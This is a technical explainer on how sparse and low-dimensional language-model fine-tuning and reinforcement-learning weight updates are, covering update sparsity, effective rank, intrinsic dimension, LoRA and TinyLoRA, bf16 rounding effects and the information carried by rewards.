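# How sparse and low-dimensional fine-tuning and reinforcement learning updates are

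## What a weight update is and the ways it can be small

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights, most of them arranged in matrices. Developers first set the weights by pretraining the model to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus. In fine-tuning, or post-training, they train it further on much less data, for example to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. Fine-tuning can usually change every weight, and it produces a new list of the same length. Subtracting the old list from the new one gives the weight delta, written ΔW for a single matrix.

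Researchers often describe these deltas as surprisingly small, but they mean different things by it. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, yet the changes had nearly the highest possible rank. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91% by adjusting 13 numbers. These results are compatible because Mukherjee and colleagues counted the weights that ordinary training changed, while Morris and colleagues counted the numbers that a deliberately restricted training run needed.

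### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model example answers and raises the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. It minimises −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), where x is the prompt, y is the example answer and π is the probability under the model. Every token of the answer is a target, including incidental wording.

Preference training starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. The common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. The pairs normally come from a fixed dataset, so the model doesn't have to generate answers during training.

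In on-policy reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on answers written by its current version. The "policy" is the model viewed as a way of choosing outputs. A scoring rule gives each answer a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far the probabilities can usefully move in one round, and typically uses a second learned model to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops that second model. It samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as matching a final answer or running unit tests. RLVR can use PPO, GRPO or one of their many variants.

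Papers define "RL" differently, so a claim like "RL updates are sparse" can cover more methods in one paper than in another. Mukherjee and colleagues, for example, include DPO, even though the DPO models they examined were trained on fixed preference pairs.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the delta and works with any of these objectives. It freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the new matrix is W + γBA, where γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, full training adjusts about 16.8 million entries, while LoRA with a single-column B and a single-row A adjusts 8,192. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a research article from the AI company Thinking Machines, this smallest setting trains about 3 million values across all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-weight model.

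### Measuring the change

**Update sparsity** is the share of weights that an update leaves unchanged. If k of a model's n weights differ between two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), the sparsity is 1 − k/n, so higher sparsity means fewer changes. The term describes only the update, not the model. A 90% sparse update changes 10% of the weights and leaves the model with as many nonzero weights as before.

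The number of weights counted as changed depends on the test for whether two values differ. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two values as equal if they are within 0.00001 of each other. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a relative margin of one thousandth of the larger weight, which for weights in the usual 16-bit format amounts to checking whether the stored bits are identical. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) compares the bits directly, but between one training step and the next, so its figure of about 99% isn't comparable with figures for a whole training run.

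**Rank** counts the independent directions in a matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each the product of one column and one row, scaled by a number called a singular value. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and a square matrix has full rank when that number equals its number of rows. The deltas of unrestricted training are full rank in this strict sense, but that is unhelpful because a trace of noise is enough to make every singular value nonzero. Researchers therefore use various kinds of effective rank, which discount the weak directions.

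Altaf (2026) describes five such measures in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. Here, σᵢ are the singular values in descending order, and pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ² is the share of the delta's "energy" in direction i. The right-hand column below gives each measure for a 4×4 matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σᵢ that are at least 1% of σ₁ | 4 |
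| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), with qᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ | 2.2 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σpᵢ² | 1.06 |
| Stable rank | 1/p₁ | 1.03 |
| 90% energy rank | fewest directions holding 90% of the energy | 1 |

So the same matrix is "full rank" or "essentially rank one" depending on the measure. The measures give different results whenever a matrix has a few strong directions and many weak ones, and Altaf finds that real fine-tuning updates have this structure.

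**Norm** measures the size of a delta. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and the spectral norm is the largest singular value. Multiplying a delta by ten multiplies both norms by ten but doesn't change its rank or its number of nonzero entries. Norm is also a poor guide to what a change does. Altaf added random noise to a model, matched in Frobenius norm to a real post-training update, and in one case GSM8K accuracy fell from 60% to 5%.

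**The number of trainable values** is how many numbers the optimiser may adjust. It is part of the training set-up and can't be determined from the finished delta. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, control it directly by writing the weights as θ = θ₀ + Pv. Here θ₀ is the list of all D starting weights, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and v is a list of d trained numbers. All D weights may change, but the overall change must be a combination of P's d columns. They raise d until performance is good enough, and use that value of d as an estimate of the task's intrinsic dimension.

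A fifth quantity is **description length**, the number of bits that someone who already has the base model needs to rebuild the update. It depends on what else that person has. Thirteen trained 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, but they are only enough for someone who also has the procedure that expands them into billions of weight changes, including the fixed random matrices or the seed that generates them. Given that shared information, the size of any description that rebuilds the update is only an upper bound on the description length, because we can't rule out a shorter one.

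Li and colleagues point out that fewer values don't automatically mean fewer bits. Their method reduces the number of free parameters but doesn't change the precision of each one. A sparse update also has to record the positions of the changed weights. Suppose a fifth of the weights change, at random positions. Recording the positions takes about 0.72 bits per weight of the model, and the new 16-bit values add 3.2, for a total of about 3.9 bits. That is about a quarter of the 16 bits per weight needed to send everything. The saving is much larger when 99% of the weights are unchanged. For consecutive training steps of a 7-billion-weight model, Miahi and Belilovsky replace a 14 GB checkpoint with a patch of about 140 MB that rebuilds the 16-bit weights exactly.

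### Three small matrices

Small examples show how freely these properties come apart. Each of the following is a possible update to a 4×4 weight matrix.

| Update | Entries changed | Rank | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 × identity | 4 of 16 | 4 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 × all-ones | 16 of 16 | 1 | 0.004 |
| v × fixed random matrix, v = 0.001 | 16 of 16 | 4 | about 0.004 |

The identity update changes only the diagonal, so it is 75% sparse, but it has full rank because its four rows point in independent directions. The all-ones update changes every entry, but its rows are identical, so it has rank 1. The random-matrix update, with entries drawn from a standard normal distribution, is large by both measures because it is dense and almost certainly has full rank. But if the random matrix was fixed in advance and training chose only v, the update has one free dimension. Full training, with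 16 free values, could in principle have produced the same matrix, so the matrix alone isn't enough to tell how many values training was free to choose.

All of these have counterparts in real models. The RL updates of Mukherjee and colleagues resemble the identity update, since they are sparse but have a rank above 99% of the maximum. Sparse updates can have high rank because even a few changes per row can make the rows independent. In a matrix with 4,096 columns, changing a random 5% of the entries changes about 200 in each row, and rows like that are almost never linear combinations of one another. A rank-1 LoRA resembles the all-ones update, since the product of a column and a row normally has no zero entries. The random projection of Li and colleagues corresponds to the random-matrix update. TinyLoRA, the 13-number method of Morris and colleagues, also multiplies trained numbers by fixed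 random matrices, but it confines the result to a few leading singular directions of the base weights, so its deltas have low rank.

### What 16-bit storage does to a delta

Most models are released and run in bf16, a number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The seven fraction bits give 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two. For a weight of size between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹, the gap is 2ᵉ⁻⁷. It is 2⁻¹³ (about 0.00012) near 0.02 and 2⁻¹⁷ (about 0.0000076), or sixteen times smaller, near 0.001. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, the median weight size was between 0.0098 and 0.0177.

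When an updated weight falls between two representable values, it is rounded to the nearer one, so a change of less than half the gap between them is lost (absorption). *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that many training programs avoid this loss by keeping a 32-bit master copy of the weights, in which every weight can change. The delta then depends on whether one computes it from the master copy or the lower-precision one.

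Rounding can turn a dense, low-rank update into a sparse, high-rank one. Take a 4×4 matrix with diagonal weights near 0.001 and all other weights near 0.02, and add 0.00001 to every entry. In exact arithmetic, this update has 16 changes and rank 1. In bf16, the twelve weights near 0.02 don't change, because the addition is only a twelfth of the gap between representable values there. The four near 0.001 each move up by one gap. The stored update is therefore 2⁻¹⁷ times the identity, with 4 changes and rank 4. Even those four changes fall below the 0.00001 tolerance used by Mukherjee and colleagues, but the relative test of Zhu and colleagues would detect them. Real weights aren't arranged this neatly, but a sparse, high-rank delta between two released checkpoints may similarly be what rounding left of a dense, low-rank change.

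### The update that would suffice and the update that training makes

Researchers can test how small an update could be and still work by restricting training in advance, for instance with LoRA or a random projection, and checking whether performance holds up. They can also study what training does without restrictions by leaving every weight free to change, then subtracting the starting weights from the final ones and measuring the difference. These two questions may have different answers.

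A toy problem from Li and colleagues illustrates the gap. There are 1,000 weights, and the task is to make the first hundred sum to 1, the second hundred sum to 2, and so on up to 10. Changing ten weights, one in each group, is enough to meet these ten conditions. Ordinary gradient descent changes all 1,000, because every weight in a group has the same influence on the sum and so receives the same update. This dense change has a smaller norm than the sparse one, since spreading a shift evenly over a hundred weights gives a tenth of the norm that moving a single weight would require.

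How many numbers are enough also depends on the test. Thirteen were enough to reach a certain score on school mathematics problems, but that doesn't show whether the resulting model matches a fully trained one on anything else.

Mukherjee and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on both questions. They trained a model with all weights free, noted which weights changed, then repeated the training from the same starting model with every other weight frozen. The second model did as well as the first or slightly better on average. Its weights matched the first model's to within 0.00001 for 94.0% of weights with DPO and 90.5% with PRIME, an on-policy method. All weights matched to within 0.0001, but that tolerance is loose because it exceeds the gap between adjacent bf16 values for any weight with magnitude below about 0.0156. Training only the changed weights was therefore sufficient in these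 two runs. But identifying those weights required a full unrestricted run, and the experiment doesn't show that so many were necessary.

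## How few trainable numbers are enough

Mukherjee and colleagues had to run full training first to find out which weights to train. Other researchers limit the number of trainable values from the start, then raise the limit until the restricted model does about as well as a fully trained one. They have applied this to small image classifiers, text models from around 2020 and, since 2025, reinforcement learning on models with several billion weights. The number of values they found sufficient ranges from 13 to millions, partly because they restrict training in different ways and set different standards of success.

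### Intrinsic dimension

The random-projection method of Li and colleagues trains a short vector v instead of the full list of weights. The intrinsic dimension is the length of the shortest v that performs well enough. The vector starts at zero, so training starts from the model's initial weights.

This can work because large networks usually have many equally good settings. In the toy problem with ten conditions on 1,000 weights, one can move from any solution in 990 independent directions without breaking a condition. The number of remaining directions, ten, is the problem's intrinsic dimension. A random flat slice through the space of weights will almost certainly meet the set of solutions if it has ten or more dimensions, and almost certainly miss it if it has nine. Similarly, a random plane in ordinary space almost always crosses a given straight line, but a random line almost never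 does. Real networks have curved solution sets, so there is no such guarantee, and one can only find out whether a slice contains a solution by training within it.

Li and colleagues count a restricted run as a success if it reaches 90% of the performance of full training. Requiring 100% made the measured dimension erratic. It could be nearly as high as the total number of weights when the fully trained model was very well tuned, or drop sharply when the restriction happened to improve the score a little.

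For a network of 199,210 weights that classifies handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), the intrinsic dimension was about 750, or 0.4% of the weights. Across 20 networks of this type, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension by only 1.33. Extra weights mostly added more ways to solve the problem. Li and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning from scratch and found that its intrinsic dimension isn't always tiny. Balancing an inverted pendulum was about 100 times easier than MNIST by this measure, but playing the video game Pong from pixels was about as hard as classifying CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

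Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pretrained language models. Because these models have already learned a lot about language, v only has to describe what fine-tuning adds. A full random matrix would have been too large to store. For RoBERTa-Large, a text model from 2019, it would have taken up 1.42 terabytes with 1,000 values in v. They instead used a structured random transform, which a program can compute as needed.

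They also introduced a structure-aware variant, which lets training change some layers more than others. The weights of layer i are θᵢ = θ₀ᵢ + λᵢ(Pv)ᵢ, where λᵢ is a trained scale for the whole layer. The m scales, one per layer, count towards the d trained values, so v has d − m entries. The table gives the number of trained values each model needed to reach 90% of full performance. MRPC asks whether two sentences are paraphrases and has about 3,700 training examples. QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing and has about 363,000.

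| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

Without the layer scales, RoBERTa-Large needed 322 trainable values for MRPC. These values also had to adjust the randomly initialized classifier on top of the model.

However, a model can reach 90% of full performance with less than 90% of the gain from full training. In an example from Aghajanyan and colleagues, full training reaches 85% accuracy, so the target is 76.5%. If the two classes were equally common, guessing would score 50%, and reaching the target would take only about three quarters of full training's gain over guessing.

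To find out why the intrinsic dimensions were so low, Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell throughout pretraining, even though pretraining didn't involve any of these tasks. Among existing models, larger ones also tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension on MRPC, but this evidence is weaker because the models' pretraining also differed. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret pretraining as learning a compression scheme for language tasks, with a better scheme allowing a shorter description of each new task.

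Aghajanyan and colleagues used this idea to study generalisation, meaning performance on examples outside the training set. Classical bounds on the gap between training and test performance depend on the number of weights, so they are useless for a model with hundreds of millions of weights fine-tuned on a few thousand examples. A compression bound instead uses the length of the trained model's description. Few models have short descriptions, so one of them is unlikely to fit thousands of examples by luck. Aghajanyan and colleagues applied such a bound with the intrinsic dimension in place of the number of weights. In their measurements, a lower intrinsic dimension also went with better test accuracy, but they compared checkpoints from different stages of pretraining, so longer pretraining could have caused both.

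All these figures are upper bounds, because a different method may succeed with fewer values. They also depend on the training procedure. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that the optimiser may fail to find a solution that a slice contains, so the measured dimension changes with the optimiser, its learning rate and the tolerance for error. In the paper's experiments on small networks, pruning most of the weights and retraining the rest often gave a low error with fewer values than a random slice needed.

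### The information in a reward

LoRA became the usual way to restrict training in practice, while random projections remained a research tool. Researchers at Thinking Machines compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full training, tuning the learning rate separately for each. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy as full training, to within the noise. On DeepMath, a larger and still harder dataset, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had almost identical learning curves under full training and under LoRA at different ranks.

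They had expected this from a bit-counting argument. In a policy-gradient method, the update for one sampled answer is S × A, where S is the gradient of the answer's log-probability and A is the advantage, a single number for how much better the answer scored than expected. S depends on the model and its answer but not on the reward, so all the update's information about the reward comes from A. If A can take B different values, that is at most log₂ B bits, so a right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit per answer.

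The MATH experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 sampled answers each, so the rewards could provide at most 320,000 bits over the whole run. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million trained values. Earlier work estimated that networks can store about 2 bits per value, which would give the adapter room for about 6 million bits, about 19 times as much as the rewards could provide.

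A right-or-wrong reward can carry at most one bit, and it carries that much only when the model gets half its answers right. At 90% right, each reward carries about 0.47 bits. If the model never succeeds, the rewards carry no information and it learns nothing. Graded or step-by-step rewards could provide more than one bit, as could other kinds of RL, such as methods that train a model to predict its environment. Thinking Machines warns that the one-bit estimate may apply only to policy gradients.

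Supervised training provides much more information, because every token of the answer is a target. Language models typically have a loss of about 1 bit per token, so a 1,000-token answer provides up to 1,000 bits. At that rate, memorising about 6 million tokens would fill a rank-1 adapter. This estimate is pessimistic, because a model can learn what is useful in a dataset without memorising all of it. In the supervised runs at Thinking Machines, low-rank adapters kept up with full training at first, then continued to improve but more slowly. The higher the rank, the later they fell behind.

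Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the storage capacity assumed in the argument. They trained adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 704 bits, and knowing a language doesn't help compress it. If the trained model can encode a sequence in 300 bits, the adapter must have stored the other 404. On a model with 2.2 million weights, LoRA stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained value, compared with 3.95 for full training. Rank-1 adapters on two larger Qwen models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per value, so the estimate of 2 bits was reasonable.

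Capacity depends on more than the number of trained values. At about the same size, an adapter on the attention matrices stored a third less than one on the MLP matrices (the other main part of each layer). Prompt tuning, which trains extra input vectors and leaves the weights unchanged, stored only 0.19 bits per value. Tan and colleagues also attached adapters to a random, untrained network. Once they let training adjust the overall scale of the network's outputs, these adapters stored at least as much as adapters on a pretrained model, so pretraining doesn't seem to increase an adapter's capacity. The fall in intrinsic dimension that Aghajanyan and colleagues saw must have another cause, and the natural one is that pretraining shortens the description of useful tasks.

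Tan and colleagues then trained the same adapter on three-digit addition with SFT and with GRPO. At the same accuracy, the adapter trained with SFT had stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples. This supports the idea that SFT stores more information in the weights than RL does, although the ratio was far below the factor of about 1,000 estimated by counting bits per token.

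The bit count limits the description length of an update, but doesn't determine its form. Suppose someone has the base model, the problems, the training program with its random seeds, and a computer that repeats the calculations exactly. Given the 320,000 rewards, which fit in 40 kilobytes, they could replay the run and recover the trained model. This is also true of full training, even if all 8 billion weights change, so the argument doesn't imply that full training makes a sparse or low-rank change. It also doesn't guarantee that a small adapter can produce the right behaviour, or that an optimiser can find the weights that do. The evidence that rank-1 adapters can learn the behaviour comes from experiments.

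If the amount of information in the reward determines the necessary rank, a more informative reward should require a higher rank. Gernitis tested this on Qwen3-1.7B in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, an unreviewed Stanford course project from 2026, using one reward per answer, per reasoning step or per token. Rank 1 matched full training in all three cases. Gernitis concludes that the capacity argument is false, but the runs were too short to show that. Each run had 1,600 answers of at most 1,536 tokens, so even the per-token reward gave at most about 2.5 million signals. Tan and colleagues count 1.15 million values in a rank-1 adapter on a model of similar size, which can hold at least 2.3 million bits. The test set also had only 100 problems.

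### TinyLoRA

LoRA has a minimum size, because even at rank 1 every matrix needs a full column and a full row. Morris and colleagues got around this with TinyLoRA, which changes each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V contain the top r singular directions of W and their singular values, and they stay frozen. P₁ to Pᵤ are fixed random r × r matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. The main experiments use r = 2 because larger values made the results worse. With u = 1, the change to each weight matrix is a fixed matrix multiplied by a single number, so training can adjust only its sign and size.

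Several matrices can also share the same v, while each keeps its own singular directions. The 7-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, or 196 in total. If v is a single number, giving each matrix its own v takes 196 trained numbers. If each group of up to 16 matrices shared one v, the total would be 13, and if all the matrices share one, it can be as low as one.

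Morris and colleagues trained this model on GSM8K with GRPO and with SFT, trying seven learning rates at each size. Its accuracy before training was 76%.

| Trained values | RL (GRPO) | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

SFT worked best with at least a million trained values. The RL run made three passes over 7,500 problems, sampling four answers to each problem per pass, so its rewards contained up to 90,000 bits. Thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold only 208 bits, so most of the information the rewards could have provided was evidently unnecessary for this score.

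School mathematics problems are easy for current models, so a second experiment is more informative. Morris and colleagues used RL on 8,523 harder problems and tested the models on six benchmarks, including competition mathematics. The table below gives the average scores in percent. The figures in brackets are the share of full training's improvement that each restricted run recovered, calculated from these averages.

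| Model | Untrained | One value per 16 matrices | One value per matrix | 100,000–130,000 values | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (66%) | 53.2 (87%) | 54.6 (96%) | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (29%) | 45.0 (80%) | 46.9 (93%) | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | not reported | 43.7 (29%) | 55.0 (80%) | 59.5 |

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 13 values recover about two thirds of the gain and 196 recover about 87%. The other two models need many more to get as far. All the shares are rough because Morris and colleagues took the untrained and fully trained scores from another group's paper, so the comparison mixes runs from different set-ups. Also, one of the benchmarks, AIME24, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

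The GSM8K results are also inconsistent. The text gives 76% as the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training, but the table of benchmark results gives 88.2%, and lists 76.0% for the 3-billion-weight model. The two experiments may have used different prompts. RL on 13 numbers gains 15 points over a baseline of 76% but only about 3 over 88.2%, and with the higher baseline, the small SFT runs would have made the model worse. A baseline of 88.2% is also already 96% of the fully trained score of 91.7%. By the 90% standard of Li and colleagues, GSM8K would then have an intrinsic dimension of zero, because the model meets the standard without further training. The average over six benchmarks is better evidence, since full training raises it by 15 points.

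13 isn't an intrinsic dimension in the original sense, because Li and colleagues search a random subspace of the weights, while TinyLoRA searches one that its designers chose using the base model's structure. TinyLoRA also rules out every other kind of change in advance, so its success doesn't show whether full training makes a change of this kind. Nor does it show whether a person could interpret the 13 numbers.

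### Why RL might need fewer values than SFT

Morris and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how easily training can separate useful information from noise. In SFT, the model has to reproduce the whole example answer, and nothing marks which features matter for correctness, so a tiny adapter uses its capacity to learn wording and format. In RL, only features that help produce correct answers correlate with high rewards, so over many samples the useful signal adds up and the rest cancels out.

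The experiment by Morris and colleagues can't confirm this, because the SFT and RL runs also trained on different answers. SFT used answers from a fixed dataset, while RL used the model's own. They acknowledge that SFT might behave differently on the model's own answers.

Other evidence suggests that it matters whether the model writes the answers it is trained on. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained TinyLoRA adapters by on-policy distillation, in which the model with the adapter writes its own answers and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of a stronger teacher. This provides far more information per answer than the right-or-wrong reward used in RL. Training rewards on mathematics were still 10% higher than with RL after the same number of steps, whereas they should have been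 lower if the amount of information were what overwhelms a tiny adapter. SFT's difficulty in TinyLoRA may therefore have less to do with the quantity of information than with having to imitate answers that the model would not have written itself.

The base model matters as much as the training method. Morris and colleagues think that the knowledge needed for GSM8K may already be in the weights, so that training only has to change the model's style, for example by making it write longer solutions. They also found that larger models needed fewer trained values, as Aghajanyan and colleagues had in 2020.

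If this is right, the 13-number result depends on what the model learned in pretraining. This is a particular concern for Qwen, whose pretraining data may have included problems similar to the test questions. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained values to reach the same performance. With fewer than five values, Llama barely improved, and it took about 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K. Researchers at Thinking Machines used Llama for their GSM8K and MATH experiments because of what was in Qwen's pretraining data. The concern therefore applies less to their finding that rank 1 is enough, but rank 1 in their experiments still meant training 3 million values.

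### Replications and contrary results

Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics. Zhu, Alur and Kang extended TinyLoRA to programming, general knowledge, database queries and a larger set of mathematics problems, using the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3.5-4B. They trained a teacher by RL with a rank-64 LoRA, then distilled it into a TinyLoRA adapter and rounded each trained number to one of five levels, which takes about 2.3 bits. The resulting models kept 84–97% of the teacher's total accuracy, so they kept a smaller share of its improvement over the original model. This is only a partial replication, because the solutions were found by RL with a much larger adapter and then distilled into the small one.

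They wanted such small updates in order to compute a compression bound of the kind that Aghajanyan and colleagues had discussed. Leaving out smaller terms, their bound is

accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − √(C ln 2 / 2m)

Here C is the length of the update's description in bits and m is the number of training problems. The mathematics dataset has 456,285 problems. With an update of 5,000 bits, the penalty is about 6 percentage points. With a rank-1 adapter of 3 million values, even at 2.3 bits each, the penalty would be about 230 points, which makes the bound useless. In all four domains, Zhu, Alur and Kang obtained bounds that exceeded the untrained model's accuracy, by 9% to 51%. The guarantee covers only new problems from the same source as the training problems.

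Steering vectors are another way to train very few values. A steering vector adds the same list of numbers to a layer's output for every input. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that training one vector per layer with RL matched fully fine-tuned models on mathematics. A vector at a single layer usually helped but didn't match the full set. For a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, one vector per layer is about 100,000 trained values. That is thousands of times more than 13 values, but about a thirtieth of the number in a rank-1 LoRA for Llama.

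*Structure Over Scale* (2026) tested different adapter ranks in RL, using Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems. Ranks 1 and 4 tied for the best accuracy, at 79.29%. Accuracy was 73.1% at rank 64 but only 4.7% at rank 128. A higher-rank adapter can represent everything that a lower-rank one can, so the collapse must be a failure of training. The paper's suggested explanation is an interaction between rank, batch size and optimisation, though the sweep used only one random seed. Researchers at Thinking Machines tuned the learning rate for each rank and had no such trouble at higher ranks. The results of these experiments therefore depend on how well the adapter is trained as well as how much it can hold.

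This complicates the main contrary result. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared more than 12 restricted training methods and concluded that RL stops working below some minimum number of trainable weights. On a 1.5-billion-weight model, full training raised average accuracy from 40.5% to 44.9%, and rank-32 LoRA raised it to 42.5%. VeRA, which trains only scaling vectors around frozen random matrices, barely raised it, to 40.7%. The paper also reports that rank-1 adapters fall short, contrary to the results at Thinking Machines.

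But Yin and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.00001, for every method in their main comparison, and small adapters often need much higher rates. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full training. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026), steering vectors needed rates of 0.05 to 0.1, compared with 0.00005 or less for full fine-tuning. VeRA may have scored close to the untrained model because training hardly changed it. This can't explain the result for IA³, another method that trains scaling vectors. IA³ reduced accuracy to 22.3%, so training clearly did change the model.

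The choice of starting model may also matter. Yin and colleagues began with models that had already learned long step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the change that takes very few trainable numbers is learning to reason at greater length. If so, these models had already made that change, and improving them further may have required more trainable numbers.

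Outside language models, rank 1 isn't always enough for RL. In the simulated control tasks in *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), any rank worked on the easier tasks, such as opening a drawer, but some others needed a rank of about 2 to 8. The networks were much smaller than language models, with about 4,000 trained values at rank 1, and had no language pretraining.

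### Tasks that require new knowledge

A model can solve a mathematics problem by combining things it already knows, but an update that teaches it an arbitrary new fact has to contain that fact. A random ten-digit phone number carries about 33 bits. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, enough for at most six phone numbers. At the 2 to 4 bits per value that Tan and colleagues measured, they would hold 26 to 52 bits, enough for at most one.

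Larger adapters can store more before reaching the same limit. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), adapters of higher rank memorised more of a fixed body of new material, but each adapter eventually reached its capacity as the amount of material increased. The amount stored per trained value was highest at low ranks, so raising the rank increased storage more slowly than it increased the number of trained values.

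RL has a further difficulty with new facts, because it can only reward answers that the model produces. Tan and colleagues tested this by planting secret numbers in the answers of some training records, which the model could not infer from the questions. SFT stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none, even though it used the same adapter. A model that guesses at random would hit an eight-digit secret once in 100 million attempts on average, and until it does, it gets no reward to learn from.

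## The rank of the change that training makes

A rank-1 LoRA can match full reinforcement learning, but LoRA forces the change in the weights to have low rank, so we can't infer from its success what rank the change has when every weight is trained. Researchers first asked that question about supervised fine-tuning, and LoRA itself was based on the guess that the rank is low.

### The low-rank hypothesis

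In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) built on Aghajanyan and colleagues' finding that training a few hundred or a few thousand numbers is often enough to fine-tune a language model. They hypothesised that the weight delta also has a low "intrinsic rank". This hypothesis doesn't follow from the earlier finding, because a random projection can produce a full-rank delta from a single trained number. If the delta does have low rank, training two thin matrices instead of the full one should lose little.

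Hu and colleagues tested the idea by comparing average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The table gives the scores, with the number of trained values in brackets.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base | 86.4 (125 million) | 87.2 (0.3 million) |
| RoBERTa-Large | 88.9 (355 million) | 89.0 (0.8 million) |
| DeBERTa-XXL | 91.1 (1.5 billion) | 91.3 (4.7 million) |

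Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and froze the MLP matrices. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, a rank of one or two was enough, although the full rank was 12,288. The scores for full fine-tuning come from earlier papers, so small differences mean little.

Similar scores also don't show that full fine-tuning and LoRA arrive at the same kind of change.

### Similar scores from different changes

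Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues compared the two kinds of change directly in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024). They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base on six classification tasks, with full training and with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 64, and reached similar accuracy. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 87.5% with full training, 86.8% at rank 1 and 87.2% at rank 64. They also examined larger Llama models that other groups had fine-tuned on mathematics, code and instructions, many of them released by Biderman and colleagues with *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024).

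Shuttleworth and colleagues' main measure is the number of intruder dimensions, which are singular directions of a tuned matrix that don't resemble any singular direction of the original. They decompose each matrix before and after training, then compare each of the ten strongest tuned directions with every original direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the highest similarity is below a chosen threshold, the direction counts as an intruder. The model's total is the sum over all its matrices.

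A direction can be unlike all the original ones, even though together they span the whole space, because it can be an equal mixture of all of them. In n dimensions, its similarity to each is only 1/√n, or about 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of RoBERTa-Base. A simple way to create an intruder is to add a strong rank-1 matrix that points in a random direction. If the added matrix is stronger than anything in the original matrix, its direction becomes the leading direction of the new one.

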